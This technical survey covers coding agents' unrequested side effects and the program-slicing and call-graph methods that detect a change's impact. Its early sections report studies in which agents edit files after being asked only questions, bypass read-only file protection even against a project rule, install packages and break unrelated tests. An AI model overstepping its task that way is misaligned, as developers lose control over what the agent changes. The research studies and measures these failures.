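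The 38% is more worrying because it comes from tasks such as moving a function, where the comparison covers the whole function and the move should leave it intact. However, a reworded docstring still counts as a change, and the researchers did not run the altered functions to see how many behaved differently.

OpenHands had the lowest rates in Overeager-Bench, but it updated unrelated files in up to 30% of the run-or-test tasks. Do and colleagues trace these updates to a file tool that can write even when a task only requires reading. A framework can therefore be good at asking before dangerous actions and still edit unrelated files.

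General advice in the prompt, such as a reminder to inspect the surrounding code, did not help much. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate of unrequested changes to the target function went from 11.9% to 11.7% in the smolagents framework and from 16.9% to 18.6% in OpenHands. Guidelines and tools chosen to suit each task, including a tool that can edit only one function, cut the rate to 0.3% in smolagents but only to 10.7% in OpenHands, where agents could still use the general file editor. All the models in this study date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

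### Questions treated as instructions

Developer complaints are another source of evidence. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to its actions. Of the 16,118 episodes they found, 10.2% involved actions beyond the stated scope. Agents typically treated a question as permission to edit, or widened a narrow task. In addition, 38.3% of episodes were labelled as breaking an explicit constraint. In one of these, a developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents overstep per request, and they exclude side effects that developers didn't notice.

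Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested how often agents treat questions as instructions. They cut 100 real Claude Code sessions at natural stopping points, then had a second model play the user and simulate the agent's tool outputs for up to three more exchanges. Starting from a real session makes the test harder to recognise, and models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In one set of audits, the user asked only "how" and "why" questions, and any file the agent created, edited or deleted counted against it.

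Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of 100 audits, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one audit, the user asked why the agent had chosen to continue silently after an error and whether this might create a duplicate task. Kimi K3 agreed with the criticism, edited three files, and added a change the user had never mentioned.

A human reviewer checked ten of these audits and agreed with the automated judge on seven. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments, Markdown text or a notes file, which the reviewer did not consider a real change. Lim and Neo still counted such edits because the user had asked for no edits. By the reviewer's standard, the judge's precision is 0.55, so the rates for edits to working code may be closer to half those above, though ten audits are too few for a firm estimate. The audits also can't show whether any edit would have changed what the program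 did, because a model simulated the tool output.

In a related set of audits, the file that the agent needed to edit was read-only. All three models usually bypassed the protection. After the researchers added a project rule against doing so, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 of 100 audits.

### Pass-to-pass tests

To find behaviour that an agent has broken, researchers mostly rerun tests that passed before the change. Programmers call it a regression when one of these tests starts to fail. SWE-bench grades a patch with fail-to-pass tests, which the fix must make pass, and pass-to-pass tests, which must keep passing. Goel and colleagues' revert test uses the same two groups.

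SWE-bench's check for regressions has a large gap. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own pull request. If the shop owner's fix had changed only the cart's test file, the grader would not run the tests for invoices, shipping or search, so an agent could break the search page entirely and still get full marks.

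Wang and colleagues reran the complete test suites on 877 accepted patches that three tools from about 2024 produced. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one test that the developers' fix passed. Regressions are more common among all patches than among accepted ones. On *TensorBench* (2026), which sets tasks in a framework for numerical computing, between 16.1% and 36.7% of patches broke at least one existing test. The newest Claude model had the lowest rate, 16.1%, down from 27.1% for its predecessor. Codex 5.4 solved more tasks than Codex 5.3, but its regression rate was higher, at 36.7% compared with 28.1%. The rate fell to 23.6% with Codex 5.5.

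### Accepted patches that behave differently

Even a complete test suite misses much of what a program does. Wang and colleagues therefore gave a language model each accepted agent patch and the developers' fix, and asked it to write tests that one would pass and the other would fail. The model succeeded for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). This is probably an undercount, because the new tests exposed only 45 of the 68 patches that had already failed the full suite.

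A patch can differ from the developers' fix without having a side effect, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 definitely wrong. Of these, 8 were incomplete or faulty fixes, and the other 14 had clear side effects. Eleven of the 14 solved the issue but broke something unrelated, and 3 made extra changes to behaviour that did not help solve it. If the sample is typical, about 5% of all accepted patches have clear side effects.

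One of the 11 concerned SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library that wrongly rejected ordinary points as having "imaginary coordinates" when its `evaluate` setting was off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which fixed the reported error but also allowed points that had imaginary coordinates. The developers instead corrected the check. A revert test would not have flagged the agent's edit, because the edit was needed to fix the reported error.

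Wang and colleagues could not judge the correctness of 51 of the 77 patches, even with the issue, the tests and the developers' fix. The true share of accepted patches with side effects could therefore be well above 5%. Their difficulty also shows that detecting a difference can be of little help when nobody has written down what the program should do.

Maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, can judge some of these cases better than outsiders. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 agent patches for three projects. In the main analysis, they reviewed only patches that had passed SWE-bench's grader. They would have rejected roughly half of these, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. (They accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that their projects had merged.) The agents used models released between mid-2024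 and late 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments.

Most reasons for rejection have little to do with scope. Maintainers could reject a patch because it failed at its main job, broke other code, or had poor code quality. The second reason is the closest to an out-of-scope side effect, since METR defined it as touching unrelated code and causing breakages. Verbose code and departures from the project's style counted as poor code quality, and a harmless but unwanted edit probably would too. METR also removed stray debugging files before the review, so the maintainers never saw one common kind of clutter. The finding that maintainers would reject half of the patches is therefore not an estimate of how many overstep.

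### Damage that appears in later tasks

Some problems with a patch may also appear only when someone builds on it. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, reconstructed 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. They ran each later task twice, with the same agent, instructions and tests. One run started from the developers' code for the earlier tasks, and the other from the agent's own. The difference between the two results measures any harm from building on the agent's code.

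The runs that start from the developers' code provide the most direct evidence about side effects. All tests from earlier tasks pass at the start of these runs, so if any fail afterwards, the agent's latest change caused the failure. Averaged over ten combinations of system and model, agents solved about 46% of the later tasks, but they solved only 34% without breaking earlier tests. So in roughly a quarter of the tasks they solved, agents broke something an earlier change had put in place.

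Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code instead of the developers'. The share they solved with all earlier tests also passing fell by 14.0 points, to 19.6%. In 68% of the runs that started from agents' code, that code already failed earlier tests, and only 1.9% of those runs ended with all tests passing. When the starting code did pass the earlier tests, agents did at least as well on their own code as on the developers', so the drop came from failures left in the code.

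The 68% includes earlier tasks that the agent never solved, so it is not a rate of side effects. In 28% of the inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task.

In one of the researchers' cases, an agent's edit caused damage that no test could have caught at the time. The agent had to make `CronTab`, a class that reads schedules, work under Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developers had redefined `xrange` for the whole file, but the agent replaced it only in the method the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. The developers later committed code that relied on their file-wide definition. When the agent then had to add support for a new way of writing weekday ranges, 8 of the 10 tests failed because `xrange` did not exist.

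The agent's original edit was smaller than the developers' and changed nothing outside the request, so it is hard to call this overreach. The case is also slightly artificial, because anyone writing the later code in the agent's version of the project would probably have noticed the missing name straight away. But it does show that a small edit isn't necessarily safe to build on.

Longer sequences produce more regressions. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models chains of 20 requests in real projects. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten on this measure, broke at least one previously passing test in 23% of its attempts at a chain. Kimi K3, the worst, did so in 43%. The broken test usually belonged to the agent's own earlier work. If every request carried the same risk, the rates per request would be about 1.3% and 2.8%. These are far below the breakage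 rate in Pan and colleagues' study, probably because the models were stronger and the requests were much more detailed, at around 600 words each instead of 24. Other models do worse over long periods. In *SWE-CI* (2026), most models caused regressions in more than three quarters of their maintenance runs.

Cuadron and Gupta also tried telling the agent when its work had failed hidden tests and giving it one chance to fix the problem. This raised the share of chains that ended with all tests passing from 51% to 59%. But a repair is another edit that can have side effects, and the extra attempt also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points.

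### What a reviewer can see in the diff

A reviewer normally sees the diff, which lists the lines a patch adds and deletes. Some of the harms in these studies are visible in the diff, but detecting others requires running the program or reading a log of what the agent did.

| Harm | Visible in the diff? | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A rewritten docstring, a leftover script, or an edit made in answer to a question | Yes | Compare the diff with the request |
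| SymPy accepting imaginary coordinates | The edit is, but its effect is easy to miss | Run the code on a point with imaginary coordinates |
| A regression in another part of the program | Only the edit that causes it | Run the tests for that part |
| The missing `xrange` | No, because the problem lies in what the patch left out | Run later code that needs it |
| A deleted password file that the project does not track | No | Compare snapshots of the disk |
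| Reading stored passwords, or installing software on the developer's machine | No | Read the log of the agent's commands |

The deleted `.env.old` would probably not show up in a pull request, because projects usually keep files with passwords out of their shared history. Changes to the machine are just as easy to miss. Using an automated judge, Do and colleagues found that OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash made unnecessary changes to its environment, such as installing packages, in 53% of the tasks that asked it to run or test a function.

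Change impact analysis starts from the edits in a patch, so it cannot detect actions that left no edit. Handling those actions requires permissions and command logs. Change impact analysis is mainly useful for regressions and cases like the SymPy patch, where the diff shows the cause but the effect appears only when other code runs, and a reviewer needs to know which code to run.

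## How does program slicing trace what an edited line can affect?

The call graph in the shop example flags `invoice.render` as a whole, whereas program slicing works on single statements. A forward slice contains every statement that a chosen line can affect, so a reviewer can use it to find particular lines to check in the invoice code. A backward slice contains every statement that can affect a chosen point.

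### A dependence graph for the invoice

Suppose `invoice.render` looks like this, with amounts stored as exact decimals:

```
 1  def render(order):
 2      date = order.date
 3      header = "Invoice of " + date
 4      name = order.customer
 5      price = money.round_price(order.amount)
 6      total = "Total: " + str(price)
 7      note = "Thank you, " + name
 8      if price > 1000:
 9          note = "Please pay by bank transfer"
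10      return [header, total, note]
```

One statement is data dependent on another if it can read a value that the other assigned. Line 6 is data dependent on line 5 because it reads `price`. Line 10 is data dependent on both line 7 and line 9 because either may have set the note it returns. A statement is control dependent on a condition if the condition decides whether the statement runs. Line 9 is control dependent on the condition in line 8.

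A program dependence graph has a node for each statement or condition and an edge for each dependence. In Horwitz, Reps and Binkley's *Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs* (1990), the graph also has an entry node, here line 1, with a control edge to every statement outside a loop or condition. The remaining edges for the invoice are:

| From line | To line | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
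| 1 | 2, 4, 5 | data (`order`) |
| 2 | 3 | data (`date`) |
| 3 | 10 | data (`header`) |
| 4 | 7 | data (`name`) |
| 5 | 6, 8 | data (`price`) |
| 6 | 10 | data (`total`) |
| 7, 9 | 10 | data (`note`) |
| 8 | 9 | control |

To compute the forward slice from the rounded price, start at line 5 and follow the edges:

1. Line 5 leads to lines 6 and 8.
2. Line 6 leads to line 10.
3. Line 8 leads to line 9.
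4. Line 9 leads to line 10, which is already in the slice and has no outgoing edges, so the search ends.

The slice contains lines 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, which make up half of the function. It excludes the date, the header, the customer's name and the default note.

Line 9 is easy to overlook when reading the patch, but it means the rounding edit can change the wording of an invoice as well as the amount. For an order of 1000.005, the old rounding rule gives 1000.00, and the invoice contains a thank-you message. The new rule gives 1000.01, and the invoice contains a request for a bank transfer.

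### Why no algorithm can always find the smallest slice

Weiser (1981), in *Program Slicing*, defined slices for debugging, where a programmer starts from a wrong value and looks for its cause, so his slices run backward. His slicing criterion is a pair ⟨i, V⟩, where i is a statement and V a set of variables, and it selects the values of V just before each execution of i. A slice is a program made by deleting statements from the original while preserving those values for every input on which the original finishes. In the invoice, a slice for `total` at line 10 needs only lines 1, 5 and 6 to compute the value. The whole program is always a slice of itself, so the useful slices are the small ones.

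No algorithm can always find the smallest slice, because that would require deciding whether two arbitrary pieces of code compute the same function. If a program contains the line `price = f(price)`, a slicer can remove it only if `f` always returns its argument unchanged. But `f` could run another procedure for as many steps as the price has cents, then return `price + 1` if that procedure has finished and `price` if it has not. The line is then removable only if the procedure never finishes, and no algorithm can decide that for every procedure.

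Slicers therefore work from dependences, which they can compute, and accept slices that are larger than necessary. *Union Slices for Program Maintenance* (Beszédes, Faragó and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a program whose only line is `x = x;`. The new value of `x` depends on the old one, so practically every slicer would keep the line, although deleting it changes nothing. Forward slices have the same weakness, because a dependence means only that a change could pass from one line to another.

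### Slicing across function calls

Most side effects of interest occur in a different function from the edit. Horwitz and colleagues join the graphs of all the functions into a system dependence graph. At each call, extra nodes represent copying the arguments into the called function and the results back. A parameter-in edge connects each argument to the function that receives it, and a parameter-out edge connects each result to the caller.

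Following all of these edges gives wrong answers, because a path can enter a function from one caller and return to a different one. If the variable that Unit B renames in `cart.total` holds the sum of the cart before rounding, a slicer that treats the renamed lines as changed follows the sum into `money.round_price`. Three functions call it, so three parameter-out edges lead out of it, and the slicer continues into invoices and tax reports. No run of the program can take those paths, because a call from `cart.total` always returns to `cart.total`.

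Horwitz and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a small program that adds the numbers from 1 to 10. It uses one `Add` procedure both to update the sum and to advance the counter. A free search wrongly reports that the sum can influence the counter.

They fix this by adding an edge at each call directly from an argument to a result, if the argument can affect that result inside the called function. Later work calls these summary edges. A slicer then makes two passes. For a forward slice, the first pass may go out to callers but may not enter called functions, so it uses the summary edges to cross each call. The second pass starts from everything found so far and may enter called functions but not return to their callers. For the rename, the first pass crosses the rounding call, reaches the result of `cart.total` and continues to `checkout.pay`. The second pass adds the code inside `money.round_price`,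 and the slice still excludes invoices and tax reports.

Matching calls with returns does not improve the result for Unit A, the new rounding rule. That edit is inside `money.round_price`, so the first pass correctly reaches all three callers, and `tax.report` is still a false alarm.

### Following one run

The slices so far are static, which means that they cover every run the program might make. A dynamic slice, which Bogdan Korel and Janusz Laski introduced in 1988, covers only the dependences that occur in one run. Beszédes and colleagues compute dynamic slices by adding logging instructions to a program, running it, and processing the log from start to finish. Whenever a statement gives a variable d a new value using the variables u₁ to uₖ, they update the set of statements that d depends on:

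deps(d) = deps(u₁) ∪ {last(u₁)} ∪ … ∪ deps(uₖ) ∪ {last(uₖ)}

Here last(u) is the line that most recently set u. The result of each condition also counts as a variable, so control dependences need no separate rule.

When the invoice runs on an order of 2.345, line 5 sets `price` from `order`, so deps(`price`) = {1}. Line 6 then sets `total` from `price`, so deps(`total`) = {1, 5}. The forward slice from line 5 consists of line 5 and every executed line whose set contains 5, which gives lines 5, 6, 8 and 10. Line 9 is missing because it did not run.

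Choosing a better input does not always help. If the tool traces the old program with the 1000.005 order as input, line 9 does not run, so the slice omits it even though the edit will make it run. Tracing the patched program would include line 9, but it would omit a line that an edit stops from running.

A dynamic slice misses other runs, but this matters less in debugging, where the developer usually has one failing run to explain. *CausalRepair* (2026) uses the failing run for automated repair, combining a static slice of the failing test with a dynamic slice of the program to give a language model only the code relevant to the failure. But a reviewer looking for side effects usually has no failing run to start from.

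Merging the dynamic slices from many runs into a union slice can recover some of the loss. Beszédes and colleagues did this for three C programs (a compression utility, a calculator and a text viewer), using 14 to 49 runs of each. The union slices covered 15% of the executable lines on average, compared with 72% for static slices. The set of dependences that can really occur is somewhere between the two, because a union slice may miss some and a static slice may include impossible ones.

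The union slices grew much more slowly after the first 3 to 15 runs, which the researchers take as a sign that the slices were approaching the full set. The slowdown could also mean that the later runs, which the researchers wrote by hand, resembled the earlier ones. All the runs together executed only 59% of the code on average, and no union slice can include a line that never ran.

### How much of a program a slice covers

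In two of those three programs, nearly every static slice contained almost the whole program. Slices were smaller on average in a much larger study, Binkley, Gold and Harman's *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007), which covers all the slices of 43 programs of up to 136,000 lines. With the most precise slicer, the average slice contained just under a third of the program. Failing to match calls with returns made slices 50% larger, bringing the average to nearly half. Slicing by whole functions instead of statements made slices 33% larger.

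The average slice size is the same for forward and backward slices if one slices from every statement, because statement A is in the forward slice of statement B exactly when B is in the backward slice of A.

A statement's presence in such a large slice is weak evidence that the edit affects it. Suppose an edit changes what happens at 1% of a program's statements, and the slice contains all of them and covers a third of the program. A statement in the slice then has a 3% chance of being affected, up from 1% for a statement picked from the whole program. If the slice covers 72% of the program, the chance is only 1.4%. Some of the real effects will also be ones the developer asked for. A statement's absence from the slice is much better evidence that the edit doesn't affect it. If the dependence graph is complete, a reviewer can ignore everything outside the slice, which is two thirds of the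 program in the first example.

### Thin and observation-based slices

In *Thin Slicing*, Sridharan, Fink and Bodík (2007) argue that slices are large mainly because relevance is defined too broadly. Their example is a Java program that reads full names, stores the first names in a list and prints them. Given "John Doe", it prints "Joh". A traditional backward slice from the print statement includes all the code in the example, even the internals of the list. A thin slice has six statements, including the faulty line that cuts the name too short.

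A thin slice keeps only the statements that compute a value or copy it towards the chosen point. It leaves out conditions, as well as statements that only set up the data structures the value passes through. A programmer can add these back step by step, and adding all of them gives the traditional slice. Sridharan and colleagues simulated a programmer who inspects statements in order of their distance from the starting point. With thin slices, the simulated programmer found the relevant statements after 3.3 times fewer inspections than with traditional slices in debugging tasks, and 9.4 times fewer in program-understanding tasks.

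Omitting conditions from a slice can hide side effects. A forward thin slice from the rounded price contains lines 5, 6, 8 and 10, but not line 9, so it misses the bank-transfer note. Sridharan and colleagues found that the conditions that matter are nearly always close to a line in the thin slice, where a reader will notice them. Line 9 is close to one too, but when a tool acts on the slice automatically, no reader is there to notice it.

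Observation-based slicing runs the program instead of building a dependence graph. It deletes some lines, runs the rest on a set of inputs, and keeps the deletion if the chosen variable still takes the same values. This removes `x = x;` immediately, and the method works for any programming language because it doesn't need to analyze the code. Its results hold only for the inputs it tried. If none of the test orders exceeds 1000, it will delete lines 8 and 9 of the invoice even when the chosen value is the note. Goel and colleagues' test-based pruning of agents' patches is similar, and it removed needed code for the same reason.

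### Comparing the old and new versions

An ordinary slicer takes the edited lines as its starting point without considering whether their behaviour changed. It therefore treats a rename in the same way as a new rounding rule. Gyori, Lahiri and Partush (2016), in *Interprocedural Semantic Change-Impact Analysis using Equivalence Relations*, avoid some of these false alarms by analysing both versions of the program together. They count an unedited statement n as impacted if, for some program input θ and some variable x that n reads,

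values(x, n, old, θ) ≠ values(x, n, new, θ)

where "values" means the sequence of values that x has at n during the run. By this definition `tax.report` is not impacted, because the amounts it handles never change.

No tool can try every input, so theirs looks for proofs of two kinds. It tries to prove that a function receives the same arguments in both versions, and that a function returns the same results when its inputs are the same. Wherever a proof succeeds, the slicer stops following the change. Where a proof fails, it continues as an ordinary slicer would, so a failed proof adds false alarms but does not hide real effects. (The guarantee assumes that the edit does not introduce an endless loop.)

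Checking that a function still gives the same output for the same arguments would not be enough, because an edit elsewhere can change the arguments it receives. In Gyori and colleagues' example, an edit makes the caller of an unedited C function, which prints a minor version number, pass a different delimiter, and this changes what the function prints.

In the shop, the tool can prove that the renamed `cart.total` passes the same sum to `money.round_price` and returns the same total. It still lists `cart.total`, since it treats every edited function as changed, but the rename goes no further. Analysing each unit separately gives:

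| Unit | Functions that a text-based slicer flags | Functions that a version-comparing slicer flags |
|---|---|---|
| A: new rounding rule | `money.round_price`, `cart.total`, `checkout.pay`, `invoice.render`, `tax.report` | the same five |
| B: renamed variable | `cart.total`, `money.round_price`, `checkout.pay` | `cart.total` |
| C: shorter timeout | `http.fetch`, `shipping.quote` | the same two |

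The tool would probably still flag `tax.report` for Unit A, because the two versions of `money.round_price` do return different results for some inputs.

The comparison is useful here only because the tool analyses each unit separately, so a reviewer can see that the rename is not responsible for the new charge at checkout. If the tool analysed the whole patch at once, both slicers would flag the same seven functions, because Unit A reaches every function that Unit B does.

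Gyori and colleagues tested their tool on 322 changes to small C programs, including 164 real changes from five GitHub projects. On average, it flagged 35% fewer lines than ordinary slicing. That average seems to weight every program equally, but the reduction ranged from 6.5% for a slide-presentation tool to 77% for a test-generation library. The presentation tool accounts for 91 of the 164 real changes. Weighting the five projects by their number of changes gives a reduction of about 23%.

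The starting point also makes the tool's improvement look larger. A plain text comparison can miss the effects of some edits, such as changes to data structures, so the researchers made both slicers treat every line of an edited function as changed. They attribute part of the improvement to narrowing this broad starting set, so a slicer that started from only the edited lines would improve less.

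The proofs make the full comparison slow. It took a median of 19 times as long as ordinary slicing and did not finish within an hour on the largest program, which has about 6,200 lines. The tool can instead start with the edited functions and work outwards, and its answer is valid whenever it stops. Comparing only the edited functions removed 22% of the flagged lines on average and took about nine times as long as ordinary slicing. On the largest program, including functions up to three calls away removed 44% of the flagged lines but took 32 minutes instead of one minute.

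### Slicing with language models

These measurements come from C and Java programs, and Python is harder to slice. Even line 2 of the invoice, which seems only to read a date, may run a hidden method that changes something else. A slicer often can't identify that method without running the program.

Language models might help because they can guess what a name refers to. *SLICEMATE* (2025) divides the work among three model-based agents, which draft a slice, verify it and fill in what is missing. On a hand-checked benchmark of 2,200 Java and Python slices, it improved F1 by an average of 22.1% over earlier tools, both traditional and learned.

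*SLICET5* (2025), however, reports that prompted models such as GPT-4 often leave out relevant code, include irrelevant code, or write code that is not in the program. These models are several generations old, so current ones may do better. *SLICET5* instead trains small models and restricts their output to prevent invented code. *Static Program Slicing Using Language Models With Dataflow-Aware Pretraining and Constrained Decoding* (2026) still shows a model making such errors. In one example, it adds two assignments that do not belong in the slice. In another, it copies a condition but drops the closing bracket, so the result is no longer a statement from the program.

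When a language model predicts a slice, a tool can catch invented lines by checking them against the source, but this check can't detect lines the model omitted. Such omissions undermine the most useful property of a static slice, which is that a reviewer can safely ignore the code outside it. It is therefore safer to use a language model to rank the lines in a conventional slice than to decide which lines to leave out.

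## How accurately do dependency graphs predict what a change affects?

A call graph lacks the statement-level detail of a slice but is quick enough to build for every patch. Musco and colleagues built call graphs for ten Java projects in at most 11 seconds each. An existing tool that first works out the dependences between statements took 16 minutes for the smallest project and more than 40 hours for the largest.

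### Following calls backwards

The caller rule described earlier amounts to following call edges backwards from each edited function until the search finds no new callers. In the shop, setting aside the three edited functions and `checkout.pay`, which the request covers, leaves `invoice.render`, `tax.report` and `shipping.quote` as possible side effects. Only the flag on `tax.report` is wrong and the search missed nothing, so precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/2. (Precision was 0.5 earlier because `checkout.pay` then counted as a false alarm.)

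The shop is an easy case because every call names the function it runs. Object-oriented programs often choose the function while running, which is called dynamic dispatch. Suppose the shop has a general `Discount` class with two subclasses, one for members and one for coupons, each with its own version of `apply`. When `cart.total` calls `discount.apply()`, the version that runs depends on the customer. If the graph has an edge only to the general `Discount.apply`, the search misses the effect of an edit to the coupon version. Adding an edge to each subclass's version fixes this, but the search then also flags callers that never receive a coupon.

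Other links don't show up as calls. Reflection is one cause, as in the multiplication example earlier. A function may also affect another by writing to a database table that the other reads. Configuration can connect even more distant code. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a timeout in a settings file that affects a database connection pool, a load balancer and a mechanism for cutting off failing services, each in a different module. An agent that changes this timeout edits no function, so a search of the call graph has no starting point.

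### A test with 17,000 artificial faults

Musco and colleagues measured how much such edges matter by planting about 17,000 artificial faults in the ten Java projects, such as `-` in place of `+` or `<=` in place of `<`. For each fault, they compared the tests that failed with the tests they reached by following the calls backwards from the fault.

They did this with four kinds of graph. The first came from the existing tool, JavaPDG, and often had no usable entry for a function in a subclass. The basic graph recorded direct calls and resolved inherited functions correctly. The hierarchy graph added edges to the versions of a function in subclasses. The field graph also linked functions that read and write the same field, which is a variable stored in an object or class. The study covers 50 combinations of project and type of fault, and averaging the published results over all 50 gives:

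| Graph | Precision | Recall | F1 | Faults with no failing test missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaPDG | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 41% |
| Basic | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 61% |
| Hierarchy | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 76% |
| Fields and hierarchy | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 80% |

The basic graph gave the best balance of precision and recall, which surprised the researchers, but its lead over the hierarchy graph is very small. The basic graph had the highest F1 of the four graphs in 18 of the 50 combinations. The hierarchy graph beat it in 16 and tied with it in 10, and their average F1 scores are the same to two decimal places.

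F1 also gives missed impacts and false alarms similar weight, which may not suit a search for side effects. The basic graph missed at least one failing test for 39% of the faults, compared with 24% for the hierarchy graph. The hierarchy graph is therefore the better choice for a reviewer who worries more about missed side effects than about extra checking. The field edges are harder to justify, since they raised recall by only about two points and lowered precision by seven.

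Accuracy depended more on the project than on the type of fault. The hierarchy graph's precision was 0.79 for one type of fault in Sonarqube, a code-quality tool, and 0.09 for another in Gson, a library that converts data to and from text. Adding hierarchy edges raised the share of faults for which the graph missed no tests by 49 percentage points in Gson, but made almost no difference in two other projects. The averages may therefore not apply to a particular team's code.

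Tests can miss changed behaviour, so some correct predictions also count as false alarms here. In one project, some tests failed only because the researchers ran several at once and the tests overwrote each other's files.

### Learning which calls pass on a fault

Many of the false alarms come from calls that exist but rarely pass a fault on to the caller. Musco and colleagues tried to learn which calls these are by giving each edge a weight between 0 and 1. All weights start at 0. If a change to function m made test t fail, the method updates every edge on the paths between them:

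p = (number of changes to m after which t failed) / (number of changes to m)

new weight = (old weight + p) / 2

When predicting a new change's impact, the search ignores edges with a weight below 0.2. On two Java projects, this raised precision from 0.52 to the 0.74 reported earlier and F1 from 0.45 to 0.64, without lowering recall.

A simpler version did nearly as well, with an F1 of 0.62. It gave an edge a weight of 1 if the edge had ever been on a path between a change and a failing test, and 0 otherwise. Most of the improvement therefore came from discarding edges that had never been on such a path. However, the method needs many examples, and it was evaluated on the same kinds of artificial fault, in the same projects, as the examples it used. The gain may be smaller for an agent's patch, which can change a function in ways that no artificial fault did.

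### Missing edges in JavaScript

Java programs declare the types of their variables, which helps a tool work out what each call can run, but JavaScript programs don't declare types and often choose functions by name while running. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an object stores a function under the name `MyPhone` and the program calls it with `obj["My" + "Phone"]()`. The name `MyPhone` doesn't appear in the call, so the graph builder in the study leaves out the edge for that call.

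The researchers ran ten versions of a small to-do-list application, most of them built with different web frameworks, and recorded every call. They checked which calls appeared in the graphs from two variants of a widely used method. The simpler variant doesn't track functions passed to or returned from other functions. Even after the researchers added missing information about JavaScript's built-in functions, the simpler variant found only 37% of the calls and the fuller variant found 76%. In the fuller variant, 70% of the missed calls were due to names that the program computes while running, as in the `MyPhone` example.

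The fuller variant can add far too many edges, so it does not solve the problem. For the version built with the React framework, it found nearly all the calls, but fewer than 5% of its edges matched a call the researchers observed. It also ran out of memory on a larger web shop, where the simpler variant missed 15,060 edges.

These figures measure the share of calls that a graph captures, which can differ from the share of affected functions that a search of the graph finds. A missing edge doesn't change the result if the search can reach the caller by another path. But if that edge is the only link between an edited function and the rest of the program, the search misses every affected function beyond it. An empty list of affected functions is therefore much less reliable for a JavaScript patch than for a Java patch.

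### Services, settings and shared data

Dependency graphs are also missing edges between separate programs. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied systems of several services, libraries and databases, where a coding agent can change one part, pass all of that part's tests and still break another. They made changes, ran the affected parts and recorded what broke. On artificial systems kept out of the training data, a search of the dependency graph predicted the broken parts with an F1 of 0.43, while a language model trained on the recorded outcomes reached 0.57.

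The graph search did better when the graph contained the relevant dependency, and the trained model did better when the dependency was missing. Neither is good at finding hidden dependencies in real code. On real libraries, the model's F1 for failures that spread through hidden dependencies was 0.14, or 0.20 when its input also described how each dependent part used the changed function or other named item.

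Su and colleagues also point out a limit that better search cannot remove. Two systems can have identical graphs and receive the same change, yet a dependent part may keep working in one and break in the other. Any method that uses only the graph and the change must make the same prediction for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. The false alarm on the shop's `tax.report` is an example of this error.

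### Learning from past changes

Co-change prediction looks for hidden links in a project's commit history. Each commit records a set of edits made together. If commits that changed `money.round_price` usually also changed the printed receipt template, a tool can suggest the template the next time someone edits the function, even if no call connects the two.

A simple version takes the most recent 100 commits that changed a function and lists everything else those commits changed. The list can be long and mostly irrelevant. *From Seed to Scope* (Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bug fix in Apache Ivy, a dependency manager, in which three source files had to change together. These files had changed together in eight earlier commits, but only one of those commits changed nothing else, and the largest changed 282 files.

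Commits like these are often tangled, meaning they combine unrelated work, so co-change prediction learns links that do not exist. It also has no history to learn from when a file is new. But in 21% of the commits that Yadavally and Nguyen tested, it found edits that a dependency graph missed, so it can usefully supplement one.

### Changed behaviour and edited code

Co-change prediction forecasts which code developers will edit, whereas Musco and colleagues' search forecasts which code will behave differently. Yan, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Code Understanding for Impact Analysis*, find both prediction targets in the literature. In some benchmarks, the correct answers come from analysing dependences or comparing runs of the program. A more popular kind takes a real commit, treats one edited function as the starting change, and counts the other edited functions as its impact.

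The shop example shows how much a dependency graph's predictions can differ from a change's actual effects. In the two versions of the rounding change described earlier, Unit A changes the rule inside `money.round_price`, while the other version adds a required argument that names the rule. For the rounding change alone, tracing the calls backwards gives the same four functions in both versions: `cart.total`, `checkout.pay`, `invoice.render` and `tax.report`.

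| Version | Callers that behave differently | Precision | Callers that also need an edit | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | `cart.total`, `checkout.pay`, `invoice.render` | 3/4 | none | 0/4 |
| Required argument | `cart.total`, `checkout.pay` | 2/4 | `cart.total`, `invoice.render`, `tax.report` | 3/4 |

For Unit A, the same four predictions are mostly right by one standard and all wrong by the other. The side effect on invoices appears only in the behaviour column, because nobody edits `invoice.render`. With the required argument, `invoice.render` appears only in the edits column, because the ripple edit keeps its behaviour the same. A high score at predicting edits shows that a tool can find ripple edits the agent forgot, but it is little evidence that the tool can find side effects.

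### Predicting edits with language models

Most recent work with language models uses the developers' edits as the correct answer. Yan and colleagues built a benchmark called Alexandria from 910 bug-fixing commits in 25 Java projects. Other researchers had already removed the unrelated changes from these commits by hand. A tool starts from each edited function in turn and has to find the other functions edited in the same commit.

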